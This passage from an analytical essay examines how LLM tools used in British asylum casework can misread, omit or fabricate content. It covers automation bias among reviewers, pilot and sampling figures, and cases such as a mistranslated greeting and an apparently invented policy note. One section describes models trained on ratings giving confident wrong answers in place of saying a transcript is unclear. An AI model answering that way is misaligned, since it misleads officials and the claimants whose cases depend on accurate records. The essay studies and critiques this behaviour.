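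People also omit details when they summarize. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it omitted less. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and about as many in those written by clinicians. But a caseworker who writes a summary has read the interview and may remember what the summary leaves out.

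### Reruns and rewording

Most systems choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Once two runs differ by a word, every later word follows from a different text, and the outputs can diverge further. Reducing the randomness does not always prevent this. Koenecke and colleagues set it to zero, and Whisper still produced different fabricated passages in April and May.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters in an official decision, the ranking of homeless households in St. Louis by need. They gave two models the answers from about 1,600 real assessments, had them choose the more vulnerable household in a large random sample of pairs, and built a ranking from the choices. They then repeated the procedure. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement between two rankings by the same model ranged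 from 0.03 to 0.48. In the worst case, a family's place in the queue would have depended almost entirely on which run the city used. The answers that most influenced the rankings also changed between runs.

The two models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, the internal numbers set during training. In a separate test on ten pairs of households, larger models such as GPT-4 mostly gave consistent answers about any one pair. Ranking people by need is also a judgment, which leaves more room for variation than summarising an interview does. Newer models can still be inconsistent, however. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on marking medical assessments, and several that were flawless on one run failed completely on another. An agency that tries a prompt only once before putting it into use therefore can't know whether the next run will be as good.

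The wording of a prompt has a similar effect. "Summarise the claimant's fear" and "Summarise why the claimant says he cannot return" mean nearly the same thing, but the model is likely to begin its summary with different words for each. A caseworker who types the second may get a summary that includes a threat missing from the first.

### Answers instead of doubt

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on human ratings. People compare two answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Raters tend to prefer a complete, confident reply to "the transcript does not make this clear", particularly if they have no time to check. Suppose the interviewer never asked what the claimant fears, and the prompt calls for a paragraph about it. Leaving it blank would be accurate, but this training makes the model more likely to write the paragraph.

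Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, traced this change across 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and reworking text such as schedules, and classed each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant (giving no real answer). Larger models with more training on instructions and feedback were right more often and avoided questions far less often, but they gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had failed to answer. The models were not much more likely to avoid harder questions, so a reader could not rely on them to decline questions beyond their ability.

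In a second experiment, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. They were reasonably good at catching errors only in easy sums and many of the anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly. Most participants were not experts, and a caseworker knows more about asylum than they did about chemistry. But checking a summary against 50 pages is much more like the hard tasks than the easy ones. Zhou and colleagues did not test models with long step-by-step reasoning or outside tools, which are now standard, so their figures are out of date. The incentive to answer remains wherever developers reward confident replies, and later methods for measuring a model's uncertainty try to counter it.

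### What newer models have fixed

Invented passages have become much rarer. When Koenecke and colleagues reran their 187 worst clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced inventions, and they found none when they ran the same clips through five rival companies' services. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful inventions on those recordings. Text summaries have also improved. Most contained unsupported content in 2020, while recent models produce it in a few percent of sentences.

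Omissions have not fallen as clearly as inventions. A large study of clinical notes, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found inventions in 1.47% of sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. This may be partly because developers have worked harder to reduce inventions, which are easier to detect.

Translation has improved unevenly. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used a model to judge translations into 40 languages without telling it which system had written them. The model rated GPT-4o's translation above that of NLLB, a dedicated translation system from 2022, in 87% of cases. The figure was 95% for GPT-5.2 but only 82% for one version of GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o. Models still translate idiom and slang poorly, and Skorobogat and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning often made translations of informal text worse.

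### Why agencies run older models

An agency may not benefit from these improvements for years. The Home Office's asylum tools, for example, run on a model from 2024. One reason for such delays is confidentiality. Pokharel and colleagues used small models for their rankings because they had to keep the households' data on their own computers, and a court with sealed files may face the same restriction. Another reason is cost, since providers charge by the amount of text and case files are long.

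Agencies also have a reasonable argument for keeping their current model. A test result applies only to the version tested, so a new model requires another round of testing and approval. Updates also sometimes make translations worse. Google's score for translating Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4 in 2026. An agency that approved the service in 2023 and never retested it would have used a much worse translator for part of that time.

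Old software can also affect products built with its output. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so its defects can spread. Whisper itself is still widely used. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

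### Whether better models will solve the problem

A good reply to these concerns is that models keep improving and agencies will eventually upgrade. Hypothetical error rates illustrate how much upgrading could help. The Home Office decides about 96,000 asylum claims a year. If 5% of summaries contained a material error, 4,800 claims would be affected, compared with 192 at 0.2%. Even if reviewers caught four in five of the older model's errors and none of the better model's, only 192 errors would get through with the better model, instead of 960.

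But reviewers would be much less likely to learn what an error looks like. Suppose a caseworker handles three claims a week and leaves after 11 months, as many do. At the higher rate, about seven of that caseworker's claims would contain a material error. At the lower rate, three in four caseworkers would never handle a claim with a material error and could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. The remaining errors would also be harder to see, because better models write more fluently. A Lowy Institute commentary warns about such hard-to-see errors in fluent translations. An agency could wrongly take the low rate as a reason to stop checking, or to use the tool for languages and tasks it has never tested.

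More capable models will not remove every cause of these errors. Even a better model cannot determine whether *u* meant "he" or "she" if the speaker never made it clear, or which detail a tribunal will find decisive two years later. It could flag the ambiguous pronoun, but only if its developers or the agency had made it do so.

Finally, averages can hide the people most at risk. Gemini 3 Flash passed 87% of Skorobogat and colleagues' tests overall, but only 40% of those on the chain with Quechua and Guarani. In the Home Office example, if 2,000 of the 96,000 claimants spoke a language in which 5% of summaries contained a material error, and the rate for everyone else were 0.1%, the overall rate would still be 0.2%. But those 2,000 people would account for more than half of all material errors.

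## How a misreading becomes a wrong decision

A model's misreading costs nobody their case until an official acts on it, and several other things have to go wrong as well. The argument that these tools cause wrong decisions has five premises:

1. The model's output enters the record, or at least the material the official works from.
2. The output is wrong on a material point.
3. Nobody catches the error before the decision.
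4. The error changes the outcome.
5. No appeal or correction arrives in time to prevent the harm.

All five conditions have to hold in the same case. The disagreement is mostly about how often this happens, not whether it can.

### A greeting translated as a threat

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant roughly "good morning". Facebook's translation software rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so Israeli police took the post as a possible threat, arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a working interpreter's retelling of the press reports, adds that no Arabic-speaking officer read the caption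 before the arrest. The police released him after the mistake was discovered, and Facebook apologised.

The first four premises clearly held. The fifth held only in part, because the correction came within hours, but after the arrest. Anyone who knew Arabic could have caught the error in seconds, and Israel has many Arabic speakers, but the police had no rule requiring one of them to check the translation. Facebook's software was a dedicated translation system rather than a general-purpose model, and one arrest doesn't show how common such cases are.

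### What the numbers could look like

The table shows how the premises combine for a hypothetical agency that produces 10,000 summaries. The 9% is the share of summaries that the Home Office found faulty in the pilot of its interview summary tool. The other rates are guesses, so the results are only illustrative.

| Step | Assumed rate | If reviewers catch 80% | If reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
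| Summaries with an error | 9% | 900 | 900 |
| Error is material | A quarter | 225 | 225 |
| Nobody catches it | 20% or 60% | 45 | 135 |
| It decides the case | Half | About 22 | About 68 |

These are wrong outcomes before any appeal, and some would grant protection to people who did not qualify. Twenty-two is a small number compared with the mistakes people already make. According to inspectors' figures, 6% of sampled British asylum decisions were "unsatisfactory and wrong", which would be 600 in 10,000.

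The same improvement in review removes a larger share of wrong outcomes when review is already good. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of wrong outcomes, whereas raising it from 40% to 50% removes only a sixth of them.

The 9% is also uncertain. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists failed 22% of the 203 summaries they checked between April and July 2026. Using 22% instead gives 55 wrong outcomes with the better reviewers and 165 with the worse ones. But the specialists could fail a summary merely for being unhelpful, so the share with a semantic error could be lower than 22%. It could also be higher, because Illingworth found that leaving out important facts is not in itself a ground for failure.

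### Errors that cluster

Models make more errors in languages with little training data, and those are often languages that few officials can read. Multiplying the rates ignores this connection because it treats them as independent, as if a reviewer were as likely to catch an error in Tigrinya as in Spanish.

Suppose the 10,000 outputs are translations, and 1,000 of them are from such languages. The model makes errors in 27% of these and in 7% of the rest, so the overall error rate is still 9%. Reviewers catch 35% of the material errors in the rare languages and 85% elsewhere. An agency that planted errors in a random selection of translations would measure a catch rate of 80%, just as in the table. But there would be about 34 wrong outcomes instead of 22, and nearly two-thirds of them would affect the 1,000 people whose translations were from the rare languages.

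A careful caseworker looks hardest at the points that most affect the decision, so reviewers may catch a larger share of material errors than of trivial ones. This works only if the caseworker knows which points those are, and when a summary leaves out a threat, the caseworker has no reason to look for it.

Using the same model in every case also links the errors across cases. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office uses its two tools in every asylum decision, and both run on the same model. If a human interpreter takes the Pashto *tarbur* to mean simply "cousin", the mistake affects that interpreter's clients and the next interpreter may well get it right, whereas a model is likely to repeat the mistake in many cases. A caseworker who reads ten claims from men who all "fear their cousin" might even suspect that somebody had coached them.

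A small quality check can easily miss a repeated error like this. If it affected 200 of the estimated 70,000 cases in those four months, a random sample of 203 would more likely than not contain none of them. But an agency that finds the error can correct it for all future cases by changing a prompt, which is much easier than retraining a hundred interpreters. If the agency has kept the old outputs, it can also search them for people the error has already affected.

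Shared errors also weaken later checks. Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges may use Copilot. Developers train their models on much the same text, so two models may misread a passage in the same way. A judge's AI summary that agrees with the caseworker's is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Entering the record

The Home Office could object to the first premise by arguing that the summary is only a working aid and not the record, since the transcript stays in the file and the caseworker still has to read it.

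That is right as a matter of procedure, but the tool saves 23 minutes per case because caseworkers spend less time on the transcript. Illingworth concludes that it saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This goes slightly too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything, as people do with a scientific paper after reading its abstract. Still, some of the saving probably comes from skipping. With a translation, the objection mostly disappears, since the translation may be the only version the official can read.

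A mistake in the official record can be hard to correct. Solicitors Journal's *NAM v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes the appeal of an Iraqi Kurdish woman who said that her brothers would kill her over her marriage. At her interview she described a tribal custom against women marrying. She later changed this account, saying that the interpreter had misunderstood her. The judge held that her own evidence undermined this explanation, because she had confirmed that someone read the interview record back to her and that she had not objected. The tribunal had several other reasons for disbelieving her, and no AI was involved.

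Reading the record back is a sensible safeguard because it lets claimants correct mistakes. But a claimant may not recognise a mistake when the same interpreter translates the record back to her, and her silence then counts against her. No one shows her a model's summary or reads it back to her, so she has no chance to correct it.

### Landing on a material point

Most errors in a long document are trivial, so assuming that a quarter are material may look alarmist. An agency could measure the share by adapting a method from a hospital pilot. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes how 31 physicians used software to draft 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They scored each error they found from 0 to 5 by how much it could harm the patient if left uncorrected. Asylum specialists could likewise score errors by their possible effect on a decision.

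The share is probably higher in asylum cases than in most paperwork, because so much depends on whether a person's accounts match. In the Kurdish woman's appeal, one inconsistency was the year she met her husband. Her earlier statements gave 2016, but at the hearing she first gave 2019. The tribunal did not accept this as a simple mistake, partly because she had held firmly to the later date. If a model copies a year wrongly, or makes the kind of pronoun error that has reportedly occurred in Afghan claims, an honest applicant can appear to be lying.

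### Whether review catches the error

The third premise is the most important because agencies rely mainly on human review to stop model errors from reaching a decision. If reviewers nearly always catch material errors, the other premises hardly matter.

The main reason to doubt human review is automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Automation bias first became known in aviation, but researchers have now tested it with language models, mostly on doctors, who are like caseworkers in that they are trained, busy and responsible for the result.

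*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial carried out in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted the model. The physicians offered the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had been trained and were free to ignore the model.

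The trial is small, and its six cases with planted errors don't represent a normal working day. But 20 hours is a substantial amount of training, so the result should worry an agency that relies on training alone to protect its caseworkers.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied why people follow bad advice. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each, first alone. The physicians then saw a model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

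The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help, and only one physician did worse with the model than without it. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The closest parallel to catching an error is the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or about 65%. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The result still matters for official work, where the usual advice is to make the model cite its sources. Citations help a reader who checks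 them critically, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions falsely attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were ratings rather than text, but the difference between less and more experienced readers is still relevant to an asylum office with high staff turnover.

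### Evidence that review works

Human reviewers do better in other studies. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers therefore caught nearly 90% of these errors, a higher rate than in the table's optimistic column. The review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

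Clinicians in live use also don't accept every AI draft unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in hospital pilots of AI-written replies to patients' messages, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. In the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with the notes of those who did not, and could tell them apart no better than chance. The doctors had evidently not copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but the comparison did not test whether they would have noticed a wrong date in the chatbot's output.

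Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks outside their normal work. All four that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find bias in such settings found much weaker evidence of it. People seem to check more carefully when the work is their own and the result matters to them.

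These findings conflict partly because reviewers differ in what they already know. A doctor who checks a note has just spoken to the patient and can compare the draft with a fresh memory. A caseworker who conducted the interview last week can do the same with a less fresh memory. An appeal judge, or a caseworker who takes over a colleague's file, has no memory of the interview. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes the resulting paradox that people can easily spot a model's nonsense on topics they know well, but overlook it on topics where they need help.

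Effort also affects whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. Summaries of 50-page interviews are a clear example of output that is hard to verify.

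### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, the reviewer first needs the source text in a form that is practical to check. The summaries in the Home Office's pilot didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. According to Illingworth, the designers left this out deliberately to keep the tool simple. To check a sentence about a second arrest, a caseworker therefore has to search the whole interview, and will do so only if they doubt the sentence.

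The reviewer also needs to know the claimant's language. Someone who reads only English can compare an English summary with an English transcript, but can't tell whether the transcript matches what the claimant said in Dari. Checking that requires the recording and a second interpreter. An agency can afford this for a sample or a disputed passage, but hardly for every case.

*For the record* covers simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Nobody can check a two-page summary against a 50-page interview that quickly. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the caseworker has to read the entire transcript. That takes up the time the agency bought the tool to save, so a manager can't count on both a full review and the time saving.

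Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the output, delay the decision and tell someone who can fix the tool. In Britain, caseworkers can report bad summaries by email. Illingworth found that the inbox received seven reports in four months, while the department handled perhaps 70,000 cases. Specialists failed more than a fifth of the summaries they sampled, so most caseworkers who received a poor one must have either not noticed or not reported it.

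A reviewer who is able to check a document may still fail to do so. In *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI*, Rowe reports on an extradition case in which the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, cited two legal authorities that did not exist and had probably come from an AI tool. The reviewing lawyer could have looked them up in a legal database but failed to check the document properly, and the two cases then appeared in another document. The service said the operative cause was human error. Somebody raised the problem before the hearing, so it did not affect the judgment, and a review of 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer found no concerns. The error was caught largely because an invented case is easy to detect once somebody thinks to look it up.

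### Changing the outcome

Even an error that nobody catches may not matter, because officials decide on all the evidence and one wrong detail seldom changes the decision. This view has some support from the Home Office, which reviewed case outcomes in its pilots and found that neither AI tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*.

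But the Home Office had removed the faulty 9% of summaries from the pilot, so this comparison can't show how faulty summaries affect decisions. A small review would also miss an effect of 22 wrong outcomes in 10,000, because a reviewer would expect to find about one in 500 cases.

A single wrong detail is also more likely to matter in cases that turn on credibility, because a judge who stops believing a person on one point may stop believing the rest. In the Kurdish woman's appeal, the tribunal rejected her whole account and so found it unnecessary to consider whether the Iraqi state could protect her or whether she could live safely elsewhere in Iraq. Such an error can come from outside the parties' evidence. In a British benefits case, *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), a lower tribunal had done its own research, obtained an incorrect result and relied on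 it in deciding whether to believe a disability claimant, without giving the claimant a chance to comment. The Upper Tribunal judge held that this was unfair. The published summary does not mention AI, but a wrong answer from an AI search tool could enter a judge's reasoning in the same way.

The Australian chief justice noted in the case of the Tamil interpreter that it is often impossible to show whether an error was decisive. The "half" in the table is therefore its least certain figure, and even a good study might not settle it.

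### Whether a remedy arrives in time

The best objection to this whole argument is Britain's appeals system, where a claimant can explain herself to a judge in person and about two in five asylum appeals succeed. If a summary left out a threat, she can describe it again, and the transcript will show that she mentioned it from the start.

The average wait for an appeal is 67 weeks across asylum and immigration cases, according to the Home Office's *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals* (2026). Claimants may also need more than one appeal. Solicitors Journal's *AM and another v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes an Iraqi Kurdish mother and daughter whose claim the Home Office refused in July 2023. A tribunal dismissed their appeal in September 2024. The Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal in 2026 because the judge had never decided whether the central events,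 including armed men at the family's home, had happened. The case did not involve AI, but it shows how slowly the system can correct a fault in reasoning that was visible in the written decision. A fault in an undisclosed AI summary would be harder to find.

The government is trying to shorten the wait. Since 12 August 2026, the tribunal has had a target of 24 weeks for new appeals from people in state-funded accommodation and from foreign offenders who are not in detention. Under a larger reform set out in the Home Office's *New independent appeals body to speed up removals*, a new authority with its own adjudicators would start hearing appeals from late 2027, and claimants would have to bring all their claims together. The government argues that repeated appeals slow the system down and that genuine refugees would be heard sooner. Amnesty objects that the bill would remove independent judicial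 scrutiny of Home Office decisions, according to the headline of Electronic Immigration Network's report on its briefing. Judges would keep some role, because the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) show that the bill that left the Commons in November 2026 includes a right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal. Faster appeals would weaken the fifth premise if they were as thorough as the present ones, but more errors might go uncorrected if adjudicators had less time to read each file.

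Some remedies come after the harm. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Press Summary* (2026) records a High Court ruling in July 2026 in favour of five people who had been removed to France, or faced removal there, under a treaty. The ruling came too late to prevent the removal of those already in France, but they could wait for it in a safe country. If a state returns someone to the police he fled from, he may not be able to use a favourable judgment.

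Mistranslations can be easier to challenge in criminal courts. The Professional Interpreter describes two American traffic stops in which police used Google Translate to ask for consent to a search. In Kansas in 2017, the software translated "Can I search the car?" with a Spanish verb that means "look for" or "find". The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court excluded the evidence less than nine months later because the driver had not clearly consented. In Pennsylvania, the software turned one answer into a remark about a bear and a suitcase, and the process took three years. Both courts could examine the software's output, but an asylum claimant who never sees the summary of her interview can't ask a judge to examine it.

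### The missing policy note on Morocco

In July 2026, the press reported an Upper Tribunal decision about a Moroccan woman who had fled to Britain with her child. She said that she had escaped a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence, and that her husband, a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. According to The Law Platform, which drew on the Guardian's reporting, the Home Office refused her claim, citing a July 2021 Country Policy and Information Note. The refusal letter said that, according to this note, Morocco offered sufficient protection to women in her position.

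The note was not in public records, and the Home Office's own country information team could not confirm that it had ever existed. The judge concluded that it apparently never had, and compared relying on it to relying on "bogus evidence". He also thought the references to the note bore "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence". He wrote that if AI was the cause, this was "an extremely serious failing".

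So the use of AI has been inferred from the letter's style but not established. The Home Office's reply did not address the point. The department later produced a different document, an unpublished internal note that it had not disclosed during the proceedings. This note did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for such women, and it acknowledged that child marriage was widespread and that the law did not explicitly criminalise marital rape. A caseworker might conceivably have cited the note under the wrong name, but that would not explain the difference in content.

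If a model did write the reference, the error was a fabrication rather than a semantic error, and it was easy to catch. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* explains that the department publishes these notes on the government website, where judges and claimants can read them, so a short search would have raised doubts about it. Yet the reference went into a refusal letter on a decisive point, and the case reached the Upper Tribunal, which normally hears appeals from a lower tribunal. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state news agency's summary of the Guardian article, states that a court had already rejected the woman's claim, citing the same note. The summary may confuse the court's decision with the Home Office's. If it is correct, at least one judge also relied on the note without looking for it.

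An omission from an interview summary could get at least as far through the process, since there is no title to search for. The fifth premise remains unresolved in the Moroccan case because the woman's appeal was still before the tribunal when the reports appeared.

The story was reported somewhat less cautiously as it spread. RIA Novosti's article opens by stating as fact that artificial intelligence invented the document. A short summary above the article, labelled as written by the agency's AI, states that the court established that the document does not exist. The article itself reports only that the document apparently never existed.

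## The British asylum summary and policy search tools

The Home Office disclosed much of what is known about its two asylum tools in response to repeated questions from outside the department. Between March and August 2026, two backbench MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy of Labour and Carla Denyer of the Greens, submitted eleven written questions and wrote to ministers, who replied with two letters. Open Rights Group combined these answers with replies to freedom of information requests. Illingworth counts ten such requests, five of which the department refused on grounds of cost. The group wants both tools suspended, so it is not neutral, but most of its figures come from the Home Office. The department has published one evaluation, which covers small pilots in 2024.

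### What a caseworker sees

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of a completed interview into a separate, much shorter document. The pilot version did not link sentences in the summary to pages of the transcript.

The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat window where caseworkers type questions. It searches for relevant passages only in the Home Office's country policy notes and its country researchers' replies to earlier queries, then writes an answer with references. Three-quarters of the pilot users who answered a survey thought the tool could do more, for instance by drawing on more sources, but the Home Office says it deliberately limited the tool so that staff would not rely on it too heavily.

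The search tool can mislead in a way the summary tool can't, because its answer also depends on the question. Suppose a caseworker asks whether the police in some country protect women from violent husbands. The country note has a paragraph about a new domestic violence law and, twenty pages later, another about officers who send women home. If the tool retrieves only the first, its answer will match that paragraph but mislead the caseworker about how the police act. Caseworkers have to open the full note before relying on it, which is a real safeguard, but the reference points to the paragraph the tool found, and they would have to read on to find the one it missed.

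The Home Office has publicly said only that the tools use "a Large Language Model". Documents that Open Rights Group obtained identify it as GPT-4o. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* and a January 2026 paper by Open Rights Group had earlier named GPT-4, an older model. The published evaluation does not identify the version used in the pilots, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot results apply to the model that caseworkers have now.

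### The 2024 pilots

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
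| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Each pilot ran in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. Staff recorded their own times. When the government announced the wider rollout in April 2025, it said the technology could save up to an hour per case, according to Electronic Immigration Network. That figure is evidently the sum of the 23 minutes and 37 minutes saved in the two pilots. The pilots took place in different units, so nobody measured an hour's saving on any case. There is some basis for adding the figures, because reading a transcript and looking up country conditions are separate jobs, but the sum assumes that each tool saves as much time when the caseworker also has the other.

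The survey was small. The often-quoted 23% of users who were "not fully confident" in the summaries appears to be six people out of 26. Only 13% of users replied in the second phase, and the evaluators left out their six responses. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported this last result as less than half saying that the tool gave them "the correct information", which changes a complaint about quantity into one about accuracy.

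The most important feature of the summary pilot was that technical specialists, whose normal work includes assessing other caseworkers' decisions, checked every summary before anyone used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. So the six people who doubted the summaries had seen only ones that a specialist had already approved, and the 23 minutes did not include the specialist's time. The then asylum minister said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods (Norris, 2026). The methods were reasonable for a first look at time savings, but they tested the model only with an expert checking its output.

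To see whether decisions had got better or worse, the evaluators checked a dip sample, a small sample of finished work, from each group. A similar proportion passed in both, and none of the reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. The evaluation does not give the size of the sample. The scoring is also rather unreliable. Tuckett reports that when senior caseworkers checked the specialists' own performance in the year to October 2025, only 38% of the checks on decisions were satisfactory. Such a measure could detect a severe drop in quality but might well miss a modest change in either direction. An assessor who finds a fact missing from a decision would also have to compare the summary with the transcript to tell whether the summary was at fault.

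### Live use since April 2026

Every decision-making unit had the search tool by July 2025. The Home Office had planned to finish rolling out the summary tool by January 2026, but it did not go live until 27 April. Three days earlier, an MP had asked how the department would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence, that assessors regularly check interviews and decisions, and that the department was setting up a way for staff to report problems. In the pilot, specialists had stopped bad summaries before caseworkers read them, but none of these measures does that. The likely reason is that properly comparing a summary with a long transcript could easily take longer than the 23 minutes the tool saves.

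Instead, specialists check a sample afterwards. Between April and July they examined 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Illingworth's account does not include a result for the other 19. Summaries that fail or that a reviewer flags go to a second review, so the 19 may have been flagged without failing. If so, 64 summaries would have qualified for the second review. Fifty-six had been through it, which would leave eight still waiting. This is a guess from the arithmetic that the department could confirm or correct.

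At the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed. The Home Office can therefore cite a confirmed failure rate of 15% of the sample, while its critics cite 22%. Both rates are well above the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different tests. Open Rights Group, as quoted by Electronic Immigration Network, also found it unclear how the specialists decide what fails. The 26 summaries that did not fail the second time suggest that the specialists disagree quite often about what makes a summary bad.

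In September 2026 the department described its marking form in a freedom of information reply. Specialists mark each summary against five criteria, but a summary fails only if a specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. A summary does not fail for a low score on relevance, another of the five criteria, which covers whether it left out the most important facts.

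In the invented case of the teacher whose brother heard the police threaten to take the teacher away next time, a summary that omitted the threat but gave every other event correctly would score well for consistency. The form would still let a specialist fail it by calling it useless for orientation. But the summary would orient a caseworker well, because it names the strike, the visits, the beating and the summons. It would lack only the detail that reveals most about what would happen to the teacher on return. The pilot, by contrast, counted missing information as grounds for removal, which makes the higher failure rate in live use harder to explain away.

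Open Rights Group says that the 203 checks covered 0.3% of the summaries generated. This is a rough estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced. The percentage comes from dividing 203 by about 70,000, which is four months of cases at an average of 17,515 a month. However, the department decides only about 96,000 asylum claims a year, and the tool was live for barely three of those four months. If it wrote one summary for each decision, there would have been about 24,000, and the specialists would have checked a little under 1%. Even that is less than half the department's target for routine sampling of caseworkers' decisions, which Tuckett gives as 2%, down from 3.5%.

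The search tool now gets less checking than the summary tool. In April, Norris said that specialists were still testing it with the country information team. By August, according to Electronic Immigration Network, his successor Anna Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped. The pilot results were fairly encouraging, with users reporting that 82% of their queries returned enough information and references. Caseworkers were less positive in the inspectors' survey of July 2025, just as the tool reached every unit. Of the 138 who gave a view on the AI tools they had used, about half agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. The survey covered all AI tools together, and some of those who answered had said elsewhere in it that they had used none.

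### A hundred runs of a rebuilt prompt

The Home Office has refused to release the prompt that specifies what the model should include in a summary. In October 2026, Illingworth wrote a reconstruction of it, sat an asylum interview as the claimant, and ran his reconstruction a hundred times to show how the summary changes from run to run.

The official checks leave open how often the model repeats an error. A specialist who reads one summary of one interview can see that it omits a threat, but not whether the model omits it nearly every time or once in fifty. The remedy depends on that frequency. An omission that recurs in nearly every run probably comes from the instructions, and rewording them might fix it for everyone. An omission that appears only in some runs is partly due to chance, so two people with the same story could receive different summaries, and a specialist might approve the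 prompt after seeing a summary that happens to include the threat.

The experiment can't measure how often the Home Office's tool goes wrong. The real prompt may be longer and more careful than the reconstruction, the department may have set the model so that its output varies less, and a single volunteer's interview does not resemble a caseload of traumatised people speaking through interpreters. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that the test takes few resources. The department has the real prompt and thousands of real transcripts, and could run the same test on a hundred of them.

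### The rules for caseworkers

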